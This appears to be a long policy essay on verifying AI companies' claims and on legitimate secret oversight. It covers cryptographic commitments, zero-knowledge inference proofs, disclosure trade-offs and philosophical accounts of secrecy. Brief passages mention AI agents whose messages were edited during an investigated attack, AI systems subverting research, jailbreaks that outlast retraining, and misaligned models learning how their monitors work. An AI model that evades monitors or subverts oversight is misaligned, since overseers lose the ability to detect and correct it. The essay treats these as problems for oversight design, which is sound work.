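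Hashing is an old technique that takes little computation. At a gigabyte per second, a company could hash a 2-terabyte model in just over half an hour. It could also hash the file in blocks, then hash the resulting fingerprints in pairs until only one remained. With two million one-megabyte blocks, it could later prove that any one block belonged to the model by revealing that block and 21 other fingerprints, which total less than a kilobyte.

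Short secrets can be guessed from their hashes. Suppose that in August Anthropic had published a hash of its private estimate of its research speed-up. Anyone could have hashed all 201 numbers from 1.00 to 3.00 in steps of 0.01 and seen which one matched. Anthropic could have prevented this by appending a long random number to the estimate before hashing it. In November, it could then have shown METR both numbers, proving that it had not changed the estimate since August.

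Commitments would be particularly useful for logs and redacted documents. If OpenAI had sent an outsider a hash of its agents' messages every hour in July, investigators could have checked whether the agents later edited those messages. California could ask companies to publish a hash of each unredacted safety document, so that a court could confirm years later that the company had kept the original. The hashes would not show that the messages or documents were true in the first place.

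### Zero-knowledge proofs and FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. *JSTprove* (2025) lists the three properties such a proof needs: an honest prover can always convince the checker (completeness), a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of doing so (soundness), and the checker learns nothing about the prover's secrets except that the statement is true (zero knowledge).

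A checker can verify a huge calculation without repeating it. A much older method for checking matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, shows how. Suppose someone claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r, then compares A(Br) with Cr. If each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, while the check takes about 300 million. If the arithmetic uses p possible values, a wrong answer passes with a probability of at most 1/p.

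In this simple version, the checker has to see the matrices. A zero-knowledge system combines random checks with commitments so that the checker doesn't need to see the weights.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains how a provider commits to a model and then proves that the model produced a given response. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters.

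*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the time, computing power and storage that FlashProve needs. Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip can then prove about 110 tokens per second, and each proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Producing a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested.

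Proofs of which AI model produced an answer are rapidly getting faster. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve averages about nine seconds.

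FlashProve proves less than a customer might assume. Solberg (2026), who built a competing system, describes FlashProve's limits in *Sable*. By default, a proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models often make between likely words, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

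The proof also applies to a modified version of the model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal numbers, and their results can change slightly with the hardware or the number of requests handled at once. FlashProve replaces these calculations with exact whole-number arithmetic. On two sets of text, the modified model chose a different next token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. An evaluator would therefore need to test the modified model, and the company would need to serve that version to customers.

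Sable can prove whole replies, including the random choices, and Solberg tested it on texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system designed to prove replies from a model as companies normally run it, without the switch to whole numbers. The system also keeps hidden prompts and reasoning secret.

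The software needs checking as well. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Constantin quotes Anthropic as calling the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

### From a tested model to a deployed one

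Suppose a regulator wants to know whether customers are using the model that an evaluator tested. The methods could work together like this:

1. In March, the company publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. In April, an evaluator tests the model in an enclave. The test program hashes the weights as it loads them and outputs that hash with the score. The evaluator sees that it matches the published one.
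3. In September, the regulator asks the company to show that the deployed model has the same hash. The company provides certificates from its servers, or zero-knowledge proofs for a sample of replies.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary published by FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods. The regulator can limit the computation needed by checking a random sample of replies. If the company secretly used another model for 1% of replies, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. FlashProve could process 500 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 80 minutes on one H100. The company would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the regulator had picked.

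The chain can still break in several places. Companies often compress a model before releasing it, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The regulator would see a mismatch but could not tell whether it was harmless. The evaluator should test the compressed version, and repeat the test if the company changes it again. FlashProve also uses its own kind of commitment, so someone would have to confirm that it refers to the same weights as the published hash. The program in the enclave could do this by computing both.

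Checking that a model's weights match does not show that the product is unchanged, because a company could add hidden instructions to the input or switch off a filter on the output without touching the weights. In a blog post, Grace Kind lists four things that have to stay intact: the input, the settings, the model and the output. During the eleven months when Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations, a hash of the weights could still have matched. For a check to catch such changes, the company would need to include its filters and instructions in the program that the servers' certificates cover.

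The regulator also learns nothing about servers or replies outside the check. A company could run the approved model for every customer and use a stronger, untested one internally. Finding that model would require accounting for all the company's chips, which is much harder than checking one server. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post by a blogger who is not an expert in the field, concludes that the tools for verifying a treaty on AI training are not ready to deploy. A pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down.

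A checker that already has the weights can use a method that takes less computation. *TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal values, which can reveal a swapped or altered model. It would suit a company checking that a cloud provider is running the company's model correctly. A regulator could use it only if the company gave it the weights or access to a trusted machine holding them.

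### What a valid proof can leave out

All these methods verify statements about files and calculations. If OpenAI had committed to the 80 or so transcripts it first gave the Hugging Face investigators, every hash would have matched, but the investigators would still have been missing most of the attack. They discovered the gap only because they could compare the transcripts with a second set of records, the agents' messages.

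A proof also cannot establish why OpenAI fired three safety researchers, or whether METR was right that Anthropic faced no obvious bottleneck to faster research. An enclave could confirm that METR had run a particular calculation on Anthropic's real data, but outsiders would still have to decide whether it was the right calculation.

The company may also control which questions anyone can ask. In the pilots that Beers and Toner describe, model owners could approve or reject every question. Beers and Toner argue that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive reasons for companies to refuse access, and that lawmakers should require companies to allow important research. The first claim was too strong for frontier models in 2025, given that the enclave pilot had used GPT-2. The case for a legal requirement holds however good the technology becomes, because a company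 can refuse to run an enclave just as it can refuse a visit.

### The sealed data centre in AI 2040

The strictest way to protect research secrets would leave outsiders almost nothing to check. *AI 2040*, a scenario published with detailed policy proposals in 2026, describes the United States and China agreeing to limit AI development and verify each other's compliance. One option in its transparency plan puts all frontier research in a sealed data centre, where researchers and auditors live and can't leave or send information out. Finished models go to separate data centres that serve customers.

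The rules are this strict because training methods are easy to memorise, and even an auditor's report could hide pieces of a model's weights in its wording. But if the auditors can't report in detail, the governments that sent them have no evidence of their own to examine. The plan acknowledges that those governments must then trust the people inside.

A milder option than the sealed data centre would let staff go home and auditors publish redacted reports. The plan's preferred option is to publish almost all research, including algorithms and code, while keeping the weights inside. It would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, slow enough that stealing the weights would take weeks. The planners guess, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under the preferred option, 47% under the milder one and 14% from the sealed data centre. They accept the extra leakage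 because they worry more about badly informed regulation than about secret projects using the leaked methods.

That preference makes more sense because the imagined agreement also limits how many new methods anyone develops. Without such limits, publishing everything could speed up every developer, which is the harm Anthropic cited when it redacted METR's assessment.

Cryptography could make the sealed data centre somewhat easier to trust. A proof could show that committed computing records contained no training run above an agreed size, and it would be short enough for both governments to inspect for hidden messages. The proof could not show whether a new model was safe to use. If the auditors split 12 to 6 on that question, as the US biosecurity board did over Fouchier's bird flu paper, the governments might learn the vote but could not judge which side was right.

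## Which information is dangerous to disclose

The planners behind *AI 2040* would let most training methods leak but would still lock up the weights. Few people in this debate want companies to publish everything or nothing, so most of the disagreement is about particular kinds of information. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Who could use the information? A bomb-maker, a spy and a rival company want different things, and some facts are useful only to a journalist or a court.
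2. What would they gain beyond what is already public?
3. How soon would they learn it anyway?
4. Would a summary serve the overseer as well?

The answers about users, gains and timing show how dangerous publication would be, and the answer about summaries shows what would be lost through secrecy. A company that wants to withhold something for safety reasons should be able to name a likely user and a real gain. Without that requirement, almost anything can be withheld, as it could under the American nuclear regulator's 2004 rule against publishing anything an attacker might find useful.

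### Ten kinds of information

| Information | Who would gain, and what | When they would learn it anyway | Would a summary do? | Publish it? | Show it to a cleared auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Thieves and rivals get the whole model | After months of costly training | Usually | No | Yes, on the company's computers |
| Security arrangements | Thieves learn where to break in | Slowly, by probing | Yes | Only a security level, confirmed by a reviewer | Yes, on site |
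| Training methods | Rivals save trial and error | Disputed | Partly | Only features that affect safety | Yes, on site |
| Raw chains of thought | Rivals can train on them in bulk | Copiers already extract some | Partly | Excerpts, and measures of how reliable they are | Yes, in bulk |
| Hazardous test questions and answers | Attackers may get instructions | Varies by question | Mostly | A redacted sample | Yes, if the auditor knows the field |
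| Capability scores | Attackers learn which model to try | Soon after release | A score is already a summary | Yes | Yes, with the data behind them |
| Unfixed weaknesses in safeguards | Attackers get a way past them | When someone else finds them | Yes, for a while | After the fix | Yes, immediately |
| Incident logs | Attackers learn of any unfixed flaws | Possibly never | Only if an outsider has checked it | A detailed timeline, without those flaws | Yes, complete |
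| Measures of research speed | Rivals learn how far ahead the company is, and perhaps why | Disputed | Partly | The estimate and its uncertainty | Yes, with the causes |
| Records of compliance with safety policies | Almost nobody who could do harm | Possibly never | Not reliably | Yes, without security details | Yes, complete |

A cleared auditor could see all ten under suitable conditions. Security arrangements and training methods need the strictest conditions, because an auditor could take that information away on a few pages.

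Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, came to a similar view in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She compared the trade secrets that AI companies most need to protect with what governments and the public most need to know. She listed four kinds of trade secret: trained models, algorithms, training data and chip designs. What governments and the public need to know included test results, the goals companies train their models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their safeguards are good enough, and how far AI has automated their own research. The two lists hardly overlap, but the overlap matters a great deal because it includes automated research, the subject on which Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence.

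Whether information is dangerous to disclose can depend on how much of it a company releases. According to Toner, Anthropic reported that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, which it judged to be attempts at distillation. That is more than 100,000 times the number of excerpts in the Hugging Face investigators' private report. A company can therefore publish a few hundred passages of raw reasoning without giving much help to anyone trying to copy its model.

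A company can also publish figures on how far anyone can rely on a model's written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four. Two measure whether the reasoning reads naturally and whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. The other two measure how well monitors detect misbehaviour and how much seeing the reasoning helps them. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four, although the figures would be of little use for training a rival model.

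Facts that are harmless on their own can also reveal something dangerous when combined. For this reason, METR's staff avoid listing what they can't access. But the nuclear regulator applied the same reasoning to a whole category of documents and ended up hiding a uranium spill, so a company that makes this argument should tell an auditor which facts it is worried about and what someone could infer from them.

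### Would disclosure speed up rivals?

The test is inconclusive for training methods and research speed, because people disagree about how much rivals would gain from disclosure. They also disagree about whether that gain would be dangerous, since a rival company may not want to hurt anyone.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who refused to sign its non-disparagement terms, argued in April 2025 that secrecy was more dangerous than disclosure. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guessed that companies typically had a new capability three to nine months before they announced it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, while using it to automate their research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown.

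A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was safe. Company leaders and a few government officials would decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned AI that this small group believed to be aligned. If the AI really was aligned, the group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

He wanted companies to keep the weights secret but to promise four kinds of openness:

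- a public scoreboard of their best internal results, once their models passed an agreed level
- monitored access to internal models for at least 10,000 outside researchers
- a public, up-to-date safety case
- freedom for employees to criticise that safety case in public without asking first

Kokotajlo had once opposed such openness because he expected it to make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening through spying and hacking. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He said he was not confident in his proposals, and accepted that they would let some bad actors learn things sooner.

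A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* replied that American companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. The commenter expected the disclosures to speed up other developers a lot by pointing them to the right line of research, helping them raise money, and giving people more chances to distil the best models.

Other readers doubted this. One thought that investors and people in the industry already had a good idea of what was going on, and that only the public lacked a source credible enough to act on. Another said that anyone could guess where a leading company was ahead, since everyone was working on the same problems, such as longer tasks and better memory. The critic replied with another worry, that companies that guard their secrets well may also be the ones that spend most on safety, in which case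 forced openness would hurt them most.

Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for the scoreboard. If rivals are already doing all they can, learning that someone is ahead won't make them go much faster. But a rival at full speed can still save months by learning which method works. His point about spying also applies better to China than to a smaller American company or a developer of open models. Wide access to internal models is the riskiest of the four proposals, because monitoring would have to stop any of the 10,000 researchers from distilling them.

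An empirical question underlies the dispute: how many months sooner would other developers reach the same capability if a company published a given item? The answer matters only if the company would have used those months well. If publication cuts a six-month lead by two months, a company that would have spent the whole lead on safety work loses two months of that work, while one that would have spent a tenth of the lead on it loses about six days.

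Nobody seems to have measured which disclosures are dangerous. IFP, an American think tank, argued in August 2026 that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general science of AI progress, so publishing industry-level measures would not change who is ahead. It made an exception for new breakthroughs, especially ones that foreign companies don't know about. IFP also thought that the public's interest in how far each company had automated its research outweighed commercial concerns, though it wanted companies to publish that information voluntarily. Its claim about what rivals know is plausible, but it gave no evidence from inside the companies.

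An evaluator with access to several companies could take the facts one company had redacted for fear of accelerating others and count how many the other companies already knew. If three out of four rivals knew most of them, publishing them would do little harm. The evaluator would need every company's permission, but it could publish the count without revealing any methods.

Companies could also report some figures only to a government, which would publish industry totals. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for how companies divide their computing power and for cases in which AI systems subvert the research process. They think outsiders could already estimate computing use and the number of researchers from public sources, which weakens the case for hiding either. But if only two companies report, each can work out the other's figure from the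 total. With more companies, an average may hide one that is moving dangerously fast.

Secrecy can also keep a race going. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes *Racing to Ruin*, a paper that models two firms competing to develop a technology that could cause a disaster. In this model, the firms can agree to slow down if they can see some of each other's progress and consider each other trustworthy and rational. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes giving rivals access to a company's internal models. Each company would then have less reason to invest in AI that speeds up its own research, since its competitors would soon share the benefit.

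The *AI 2040 transparency plan* makes a similar argument about models that reason without writing their reasoning down. Many researchers would regret losing the ability to read a model's reasoning, but each company fears that another will gain an advantage by giving it up. If every company had to publish its methods, that advantage would disappear immediately, and companies would be much less tempted to build such models.

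These arguments depend on every major developer disclosing. A company that published its methods alone would lose its lead without slowing anyone down. By 2026 Kokotajlo was pairing openness with a US-China deal to limit the speed of AI research, according to an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Without such a deal, companies have a reasonable case for keeping new training methods secret, but a weak one for hiding how fast they are progressing. A company could publish its estimated speed-up, along with the reasons for doubting it, and withhold the techniques behind it. Redactions made to avoid acceleration should also expire. A method that would help rivals today may be common knowledge in a year, so an auditor could review each redaction every six months and release any methods that rivals already know.

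### Security by obscurity

Computer security experts use the phrase "security by obscurity" to criticize people who protect a system mainly by hiding how it works. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace this criticism back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder. But a company that relies on hiding may feel safer than it is, and it loses the help of outsiders who would have found its mistakes. People who find a flaw now usually report it privately, give the developer time to fix it and then publish it.

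The filters and monitors around an AI model probably won't work for long if they depend on a secret design, because anyone with an account can try thousands of phrasings on a filter. A company could publish what the filter is supposed to block, how it works in general and how often testers have beaten it. It could keep secret the details that it can change if they leak, such as the exact score at which the filter blocks a message.

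The argument doesn't extend to weights. Kerckhoffs still expected armies to keep the key to a cipher secret, and a key is small and easy to replace if it is lost. A company can't make a stolen model stop working.

Some weaknesses in AI safeguards are a middle case because nobody knows how to fix them properly. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that, for this reason, AI may have more in common with biosecurity than with computer security. Developers can often repair ordinary software in days or weeks, but a trick that gets past a model's refusals may work again in slightly different words after the company has retrained the model. A fixed publication deadline could therefore arrive before any real fix. The company could tell an auditor and other developers immediately, and publish only the kind of weakness and how serious it is.

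Tests also differ from ciphers because developers can train their models to do well on a test they know. Hall and colleagues found no good parallel to this in security research. They still see important benefits in publishing such measures, since analysing a system with its measures redacted gives a very incomplete picture. If a test is harmless, evaluators could publish its old questions once they have replaced them with new ones.

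Kerckhoffs' advice also applies to monitoring a misaligned model. A company should assume that the model will find out how the monitors work, and test the monitors against an attacker who already knows this.

Hall and colleagues' example of anonymised data supports both openness and caution. Organisations such as AOL and Netflix released user records that they believed nobody could trace to individuals, and researchers then identified people in them. Others had voiced doubts earlier, but organisations became more careful only after seeing attacks that worked. Open research showed that the data was less safe than the organisations had believed, but they could not take back what they had already released.

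### What withholding costs

Withholding information about a danger can leave the people who must defend against it unprepared. If a company discovers that its model can break into a common type of industrial controller, electricity companies need to know before attackers work it out. The company can warn them without publishing the method, but it does have to tell someone outside the company. Some biosecurity board members made a similar point about flu surveillance when they voted to publish the H5N1 papers.

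Secrecy also leaves mistakes uncorrected, even when a good evaluator has access. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR staff member who ran the four-company pilot, describes how this happened. Every question METR put to the companies needed an obvious connection to misalignment. METR could ask whether a model could reason without writing in English, but could not ask a company to describe its training in detail. The staff member's friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

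For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the answers. Once the companies finished their redactions and more people could discuss the evidence, many new considerations came up. The post does not say what they were or whether they would have changed METR's conclusions, but it shows why a summary can be inadequate for an overseer who doesn't yet know what to ask. The same METR staff member accepts that publishing all research would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and expects a more limited system based on auditing.

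A company can also cite safety to hide a commercial motive, or it may have both reasons, as Anthropic said it had for its cuts to METR's November assessment. Toner told senators that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse for keeping quiet about risks. To make such excuses harder, a company could mark each redaction as safety or commercial and, for the safety ones, explain to an auditor how the material could be misused and by whom. The auditor could then publish how many of the safety claims seemed justified.

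Openness can also discourage companies from studying their own models' failures, a problem *AI 2040* calls "safety theater". Requiring every company to run certain tests would reduce this, though a company could still choose not to investigate something new.

### Could stronger security make things worse?

Some people who worry about AI are sceptical even of better protection for model weights. Nobody would gain much by spending billions to train a new model first if anyone could steal it as soon as it was trained. Making theft impossible might let the winner dominate everyone else, which would intensify the race. A government that could not see what its rival had built might also assume the worst and speed up its own programme.

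Investors' behaviour is evidence against the first part of this argument, that weak security makes the race unprofitable. OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025, when no frontier company could have kept out a determined state.

Theft can also take away the time a leading company needs to be careful. Suppose the company could build a far more capable model in eight months at full speed. If a rival has stolen its current model and might need only five months to do the same, the company will feel that it can't slow down. If the rival first had to spend a year matching the current model, the company would have 17 months, so it could spend almost nine extra months on safety and still finish first.

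The company might use those months to increase its lead instead, and if it worked in secret, nobody outside could object. This is a good reason to combine strong protection for the weights with more openness about what the model can do. Test results and monitored access could also reassure a rival government without giving it a copy, although the government would need a way to verify that it was seeing the company's best model.

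## Whether oversight out of public view can be legitimate and trusted

When METR examines a company in confidence, the public hears its conclusion but sees little of the evidence. This is much the same problem a government has when it sees only what its rival chooses to show. Does this kind of oversight find problems and get them fixed? Is it legitimate, meaning that the overseers are entitled to act for the public in this way? And do people trust it?

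Whether oversight is effective, whether it is legitimate and whether people trust it are separate questions. The American nuclear regulator worked with the Tennessee plant to fix the hazard behind its uranium spill, so its secret oversight was partly effective. But it was not legitimate, because residents had a right to request a hearing and didn't know they had a reason to. California's confidential reports on internal models have a good claim to legitimacy because the legislature openly voted for them, but the summaries may contain too little detail for officials to spot a dangerous model. People can also trust oversight that is failing, as Enron's investors trusted its auditor until the company collapsed.

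Oversight can also be lawful and still lose people's trust. In 1978 the US Congress passed a public law creating the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance requests in secret. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much surveillance the court had approved. The law professor Steve Vladeck argued in Just Security's *Espionage Porn and Democratic Platitudes* that the oversight system Congress set up in the 1970s had broken down. A commentator in Lawfare described a gloomier worry, that more checks would never bring the promised legitimacy while the process stayed classified.

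### Kant's publicity test

Philosophers have mostly discussed secrecy in connection with governments. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If it announced the plan, the small states would unite against it. The plan depends on secrecy, and Kant took this as a sign of injustice.

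The test permits a good deal of secrecy. An AI company could announce that it removes details that would help someone steal its models, and the policy would still work. But a policy of removing embarrassing findings and calling them dangerous would fail once announced, because readers would stop believing the company's explanations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out several weaknesses in Kant's publicity test. Kant meant it only to rule principles out, so a principle that passes may still be unjust. The result also depends on how broadly the principle is stated, and Kant gives no rule for choosing. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would ruin it, but that does not make the raid unjust. They could safely announce the general principle that they sometimes plan raids in secret. Similarly, a company might fail the test with "we hide how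 close our estimate is to the warning threshold" and pass it with "we protect sensitive information".

The test is also too easy for the powerful to pass. A state strong enough to ignore its neighbours could announce the annexation and carry it out anyway. Likewise, an AI company that governments could not do without might openly refuse inspection and lose nothing.

Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view. He thought it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. He reasoned partly that the public would likely misunderstand complicated moral rules. A company leader who expected the public to panic about a new model could reason the same way. The leader might be correct, but outsiders couldn't tell that reasoning from a self-serving excuse.

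John Rawls brought publicity back into modern political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he held that citizens of a just society know the principles their institutions follow and know that others accept them too. In his later work on public reason, he argued that officials should justify basic uses of political power with reasons that people of different outlooks could reasonably accept. He was writing about a society's main institutions, so his theory does not settle what a company may cut from a report. But it does count against a government that inspects companies under rules it won't publish. Officials can keep a hacking test secret and still explain, in terms their opponents could accept, who has to take it and why.

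### Approving the policy instead of the secret

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, addressed the problem more directly in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Citizens may want some policies that only work in secret, but they can't approve a policy they can't see, and revealing it would stop it from working. Thompson's solution, as summarised in Dorota Mokrosinska's *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), is "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The public debates and approves rules about what officials may hide, and officials then decide what to hide under those rules. For example, voters can decide whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are.

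*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) divides this kind of consent into three moments. First, people decide publicly how much openness to give up. Then officials act, and people may not know whether they would approve. Finally, people find out and judge. For AI, a legislature might allow companies to redact certain security details, a company might then redact them, and everyone could read the removed text some years later.

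Thompson also required that the secrecy be necessary, but Mokrosinska doubts that this requirement can limit secrecy much. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she considers the view that a government may override people's right to hold it to account once a threat is serious enough. On that view, each new threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold. The British government used a power meant for exceptional cases to veto the release of cabinet minutes about Iraq. The Information Commissioner replied that the most significant minutes would, by definition, always be exceptional.

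The argument that disclosure would speed up rivals could similarly be used to justify more and more secrecy. As AI does more of the research, more findings about how a company works will be useful to competitors, and an exception for such findings could end up covering most of what an overseer wants to publish. Rules written in advance about what can be withheld would make it harder to stretch the exception that far.

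Mokrosinska accepts that governments will sometimes break their own principles in an emergency. Borrowing a distinction from David Owen, she says that the public may later vindicate an act that had no justification at the time, by concluding that it has no reason to regret what officials did. But people can't vindicate an act they never hear of, which is a strong reason to set a date for disclosing secrets.

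It is less clear how far this applies to private companies. Nobody elects Anthropic's managers, and a company may keep many things confidential without asking the public. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, argues that duties of transparency bind private actors as well as public ones, within limits. The argument is most convincing when a company asks the public to bear a risk based on evidence it withholds. Anthropic and METR have published the terms of their arrangement, which meets half of Thompson's requirement. But the public has had no chance to approve those terms, because the two organisations agreed them between themselves.

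### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

Pozen also distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is shallow if ordinary people know that someone is withholding information and can roughly guess what it concerns. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence. Most secrets fall between the two, depending on how many people know, how varied they are, how much they know and how early they find out.

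Deep secrets are harder to justify because nobody outside the group can object to them. Freedom of information requests and lawsuits are of little use against them, since a person has to know roughly what to ask for. The *Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons in 2005, perhaps four years after the agency set them up. Pozen doubts that people can consent in advance to deep secrecy, because they would be agreeing to actions they could never learn about or influence.

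METR's redaction statement in November made Anthropic's secret a shallow one, because readers knew that evidence was missing and broadly what it was about. Anthropic's August phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" hid more, because readers could not tell from it how close the private estimate was. That secret was still not as deep as it could have been, since METR had read the estimate. A company's silent withdrawal from METR's four-company pilot would likewise have been known to METR but hidden from the public.

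A vague warning may not be enough. During the Second World War, Americans knew their government was developing weapons, but few could have guessed that one was an atomic bomb. Pozen uses the example to show that a secret can look shallow or deep depending on how specifically someone describes it. People who know AI companies have unreleased models may still have no idea what those models can do.

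Pozen suggests making officials disclose that they have taken a certain type of decision, and on what legal authority, without revealing the details. Legislators could see more than the public. He also mentions Sweden, where government departments list their documents in an official register, including those they may refuse to release. An AI company could keep a similar register of its internal risk assessments, showing the date and subject of each. Legislators would then know which ones to ask for.

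### When the overseer shares the secret

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that any confidential overseer can solve the problem for long. *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"* (Sagar, 2013), a short piece about his book, considers a "secrecy regulator", a court or expert panel that would decide which secrets the US president must share with Congress. Sagar argues that its members might lack the political knowledge to tell a cover-up from a delicate negotiation. They would also have to weigh costs that nobody can measure objectively, so their decisions would depend partly on how much they valued public participation. And because their decisions would matter politically, someone would try to capture the regulator. Outsiders could not see whether this had happened, since the members would have to work in private to protect the secrets.

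According to Claremont Review of Books, Sagar thinks that even a small group of elected politicians in Congress with access to everything would come under suspicion, because the public could not see how it behaved. Members who now get secret briefings also can't lawfully reveal a matter or investigate it in public unless something else brings it to light, according to a CIA-published review of Sagar's book.

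Overseers can be captured without bribery or political pressure. An evaluator who spends months with a company's staff, hears their explanations every day and can't discuss the evidence with anyone else may gradually come to see the risks as they do. Judges can also defer to the people they oversee because they are modest about their own expertise. In a 1980 case that Sagar discusses, the CIA refused to say what it had paid some private lawyers, arguing that an analyst could work out the size of a covert operation from the legal bill. The judge accepted this, explaining that a court without expertise had to give the agency's statements substantial weight. A regulator with a handful of AI specialists would be tempted to defer to a frontier company in the same way.

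*Secrets and Leaks* (Aftergood, 2014), a review of Sagar's book, reports that between 1996 and 2012 a US government appeals panel completely overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%. These figures show that people inside the system, with full access to the secrets, can disagree with their colleagues quite often. But the panel reviewed only decisions that somebody had appealed, so we can't conclude that two-thirds of all classification was excessive.

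This evidence does not refute Sagar's more basic argument. In Just Security's *Who Watches the Watchers?*, he argues that as long as there is secrecy, someone must have the "final, unreviewable say" about it, and people would have to trust that person for some reason other than public debate. He suggests that people might trust the decision-makers because they are honourable, were chosen carefully or agree with one another. Agreement is the easiest of these for an outsider to use. If two evaluators with different funders and different views about AI read the same private evidence and reach the same conclusion, capture is less likely to explain it.

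Sagar reluctantly relies on whistleblowers. He would excuse an official who breaks the law to reveal a secret if the disclosure exposes an abuse of authority, rests on clear evidence, poses no disproportionate threat to public safety and goes no further than necessary. He thinks the official should normally do this openly, but would allow anonymity in cases of gross wrongdoing. He admits that the public will often be unable to tell which leaks are reliable. His argument is still a good reason not to use confidential oversight to justify punishing employees who speak to someone else.

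### Five conditions and two cases

These arguments suggest five conditions for legitimate oversight in secret:

- **Public rules.** The public should be able to debate what overseers examine and what they may hide. *Secret Law* (2018), a law journal article, includes a related principle, that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law.
- **A known overseer with power to compel.** People need to know who is responsible, and that the company can't end the inquiry by refusing to cooperate.
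- **Notice of what is missing.** The overseer should say what kind of material it has withheld and why, so that no important secret is a deep one.
- **An appeal against redactions.** Someone other than the company and its usual evaluator should be able to read the material and order its release.
- **Release after a set time.** Otherwise the public can never judge whether the secrecy was worthwhile.

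The White House framework and METR's November assessment of Anthropic each meet some of them.

| Condition | White House framework | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public rules | No; the public has only leaks | Yes, though no public body approved them |
| Known overseer with power to compel | Known agencies, but a formally voluntary scheme | Known evaluator, no power to compel |
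| Notice of what is missing | Partly, and only after a lawsuit | Yes, in general terms |
| Appeal | Yes, to a federal court | No independent appeal |
| Release after a set time | No date announced | No date announced |

Publishing its rules is the easiest condition for the White House to meet, but it is the one on which the White House does worst. Voters can't debate the rules until they can read them. The right to go to court is valuable, even though judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Aftergood mentions two cases in which judges ordered agencies to give them classified records so that they could decide for themselves whether the secrecy was necessary.

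METR has been much more open about its terms, but when a British parliamentary committee asked for the full assessment, Anthropic could refuse. METR's work may be good, and readers may have sound reasons to believe it, but it does not give the public any authority over the company. Governments should not treat it as a substitute for oversight that gives the public that authority.

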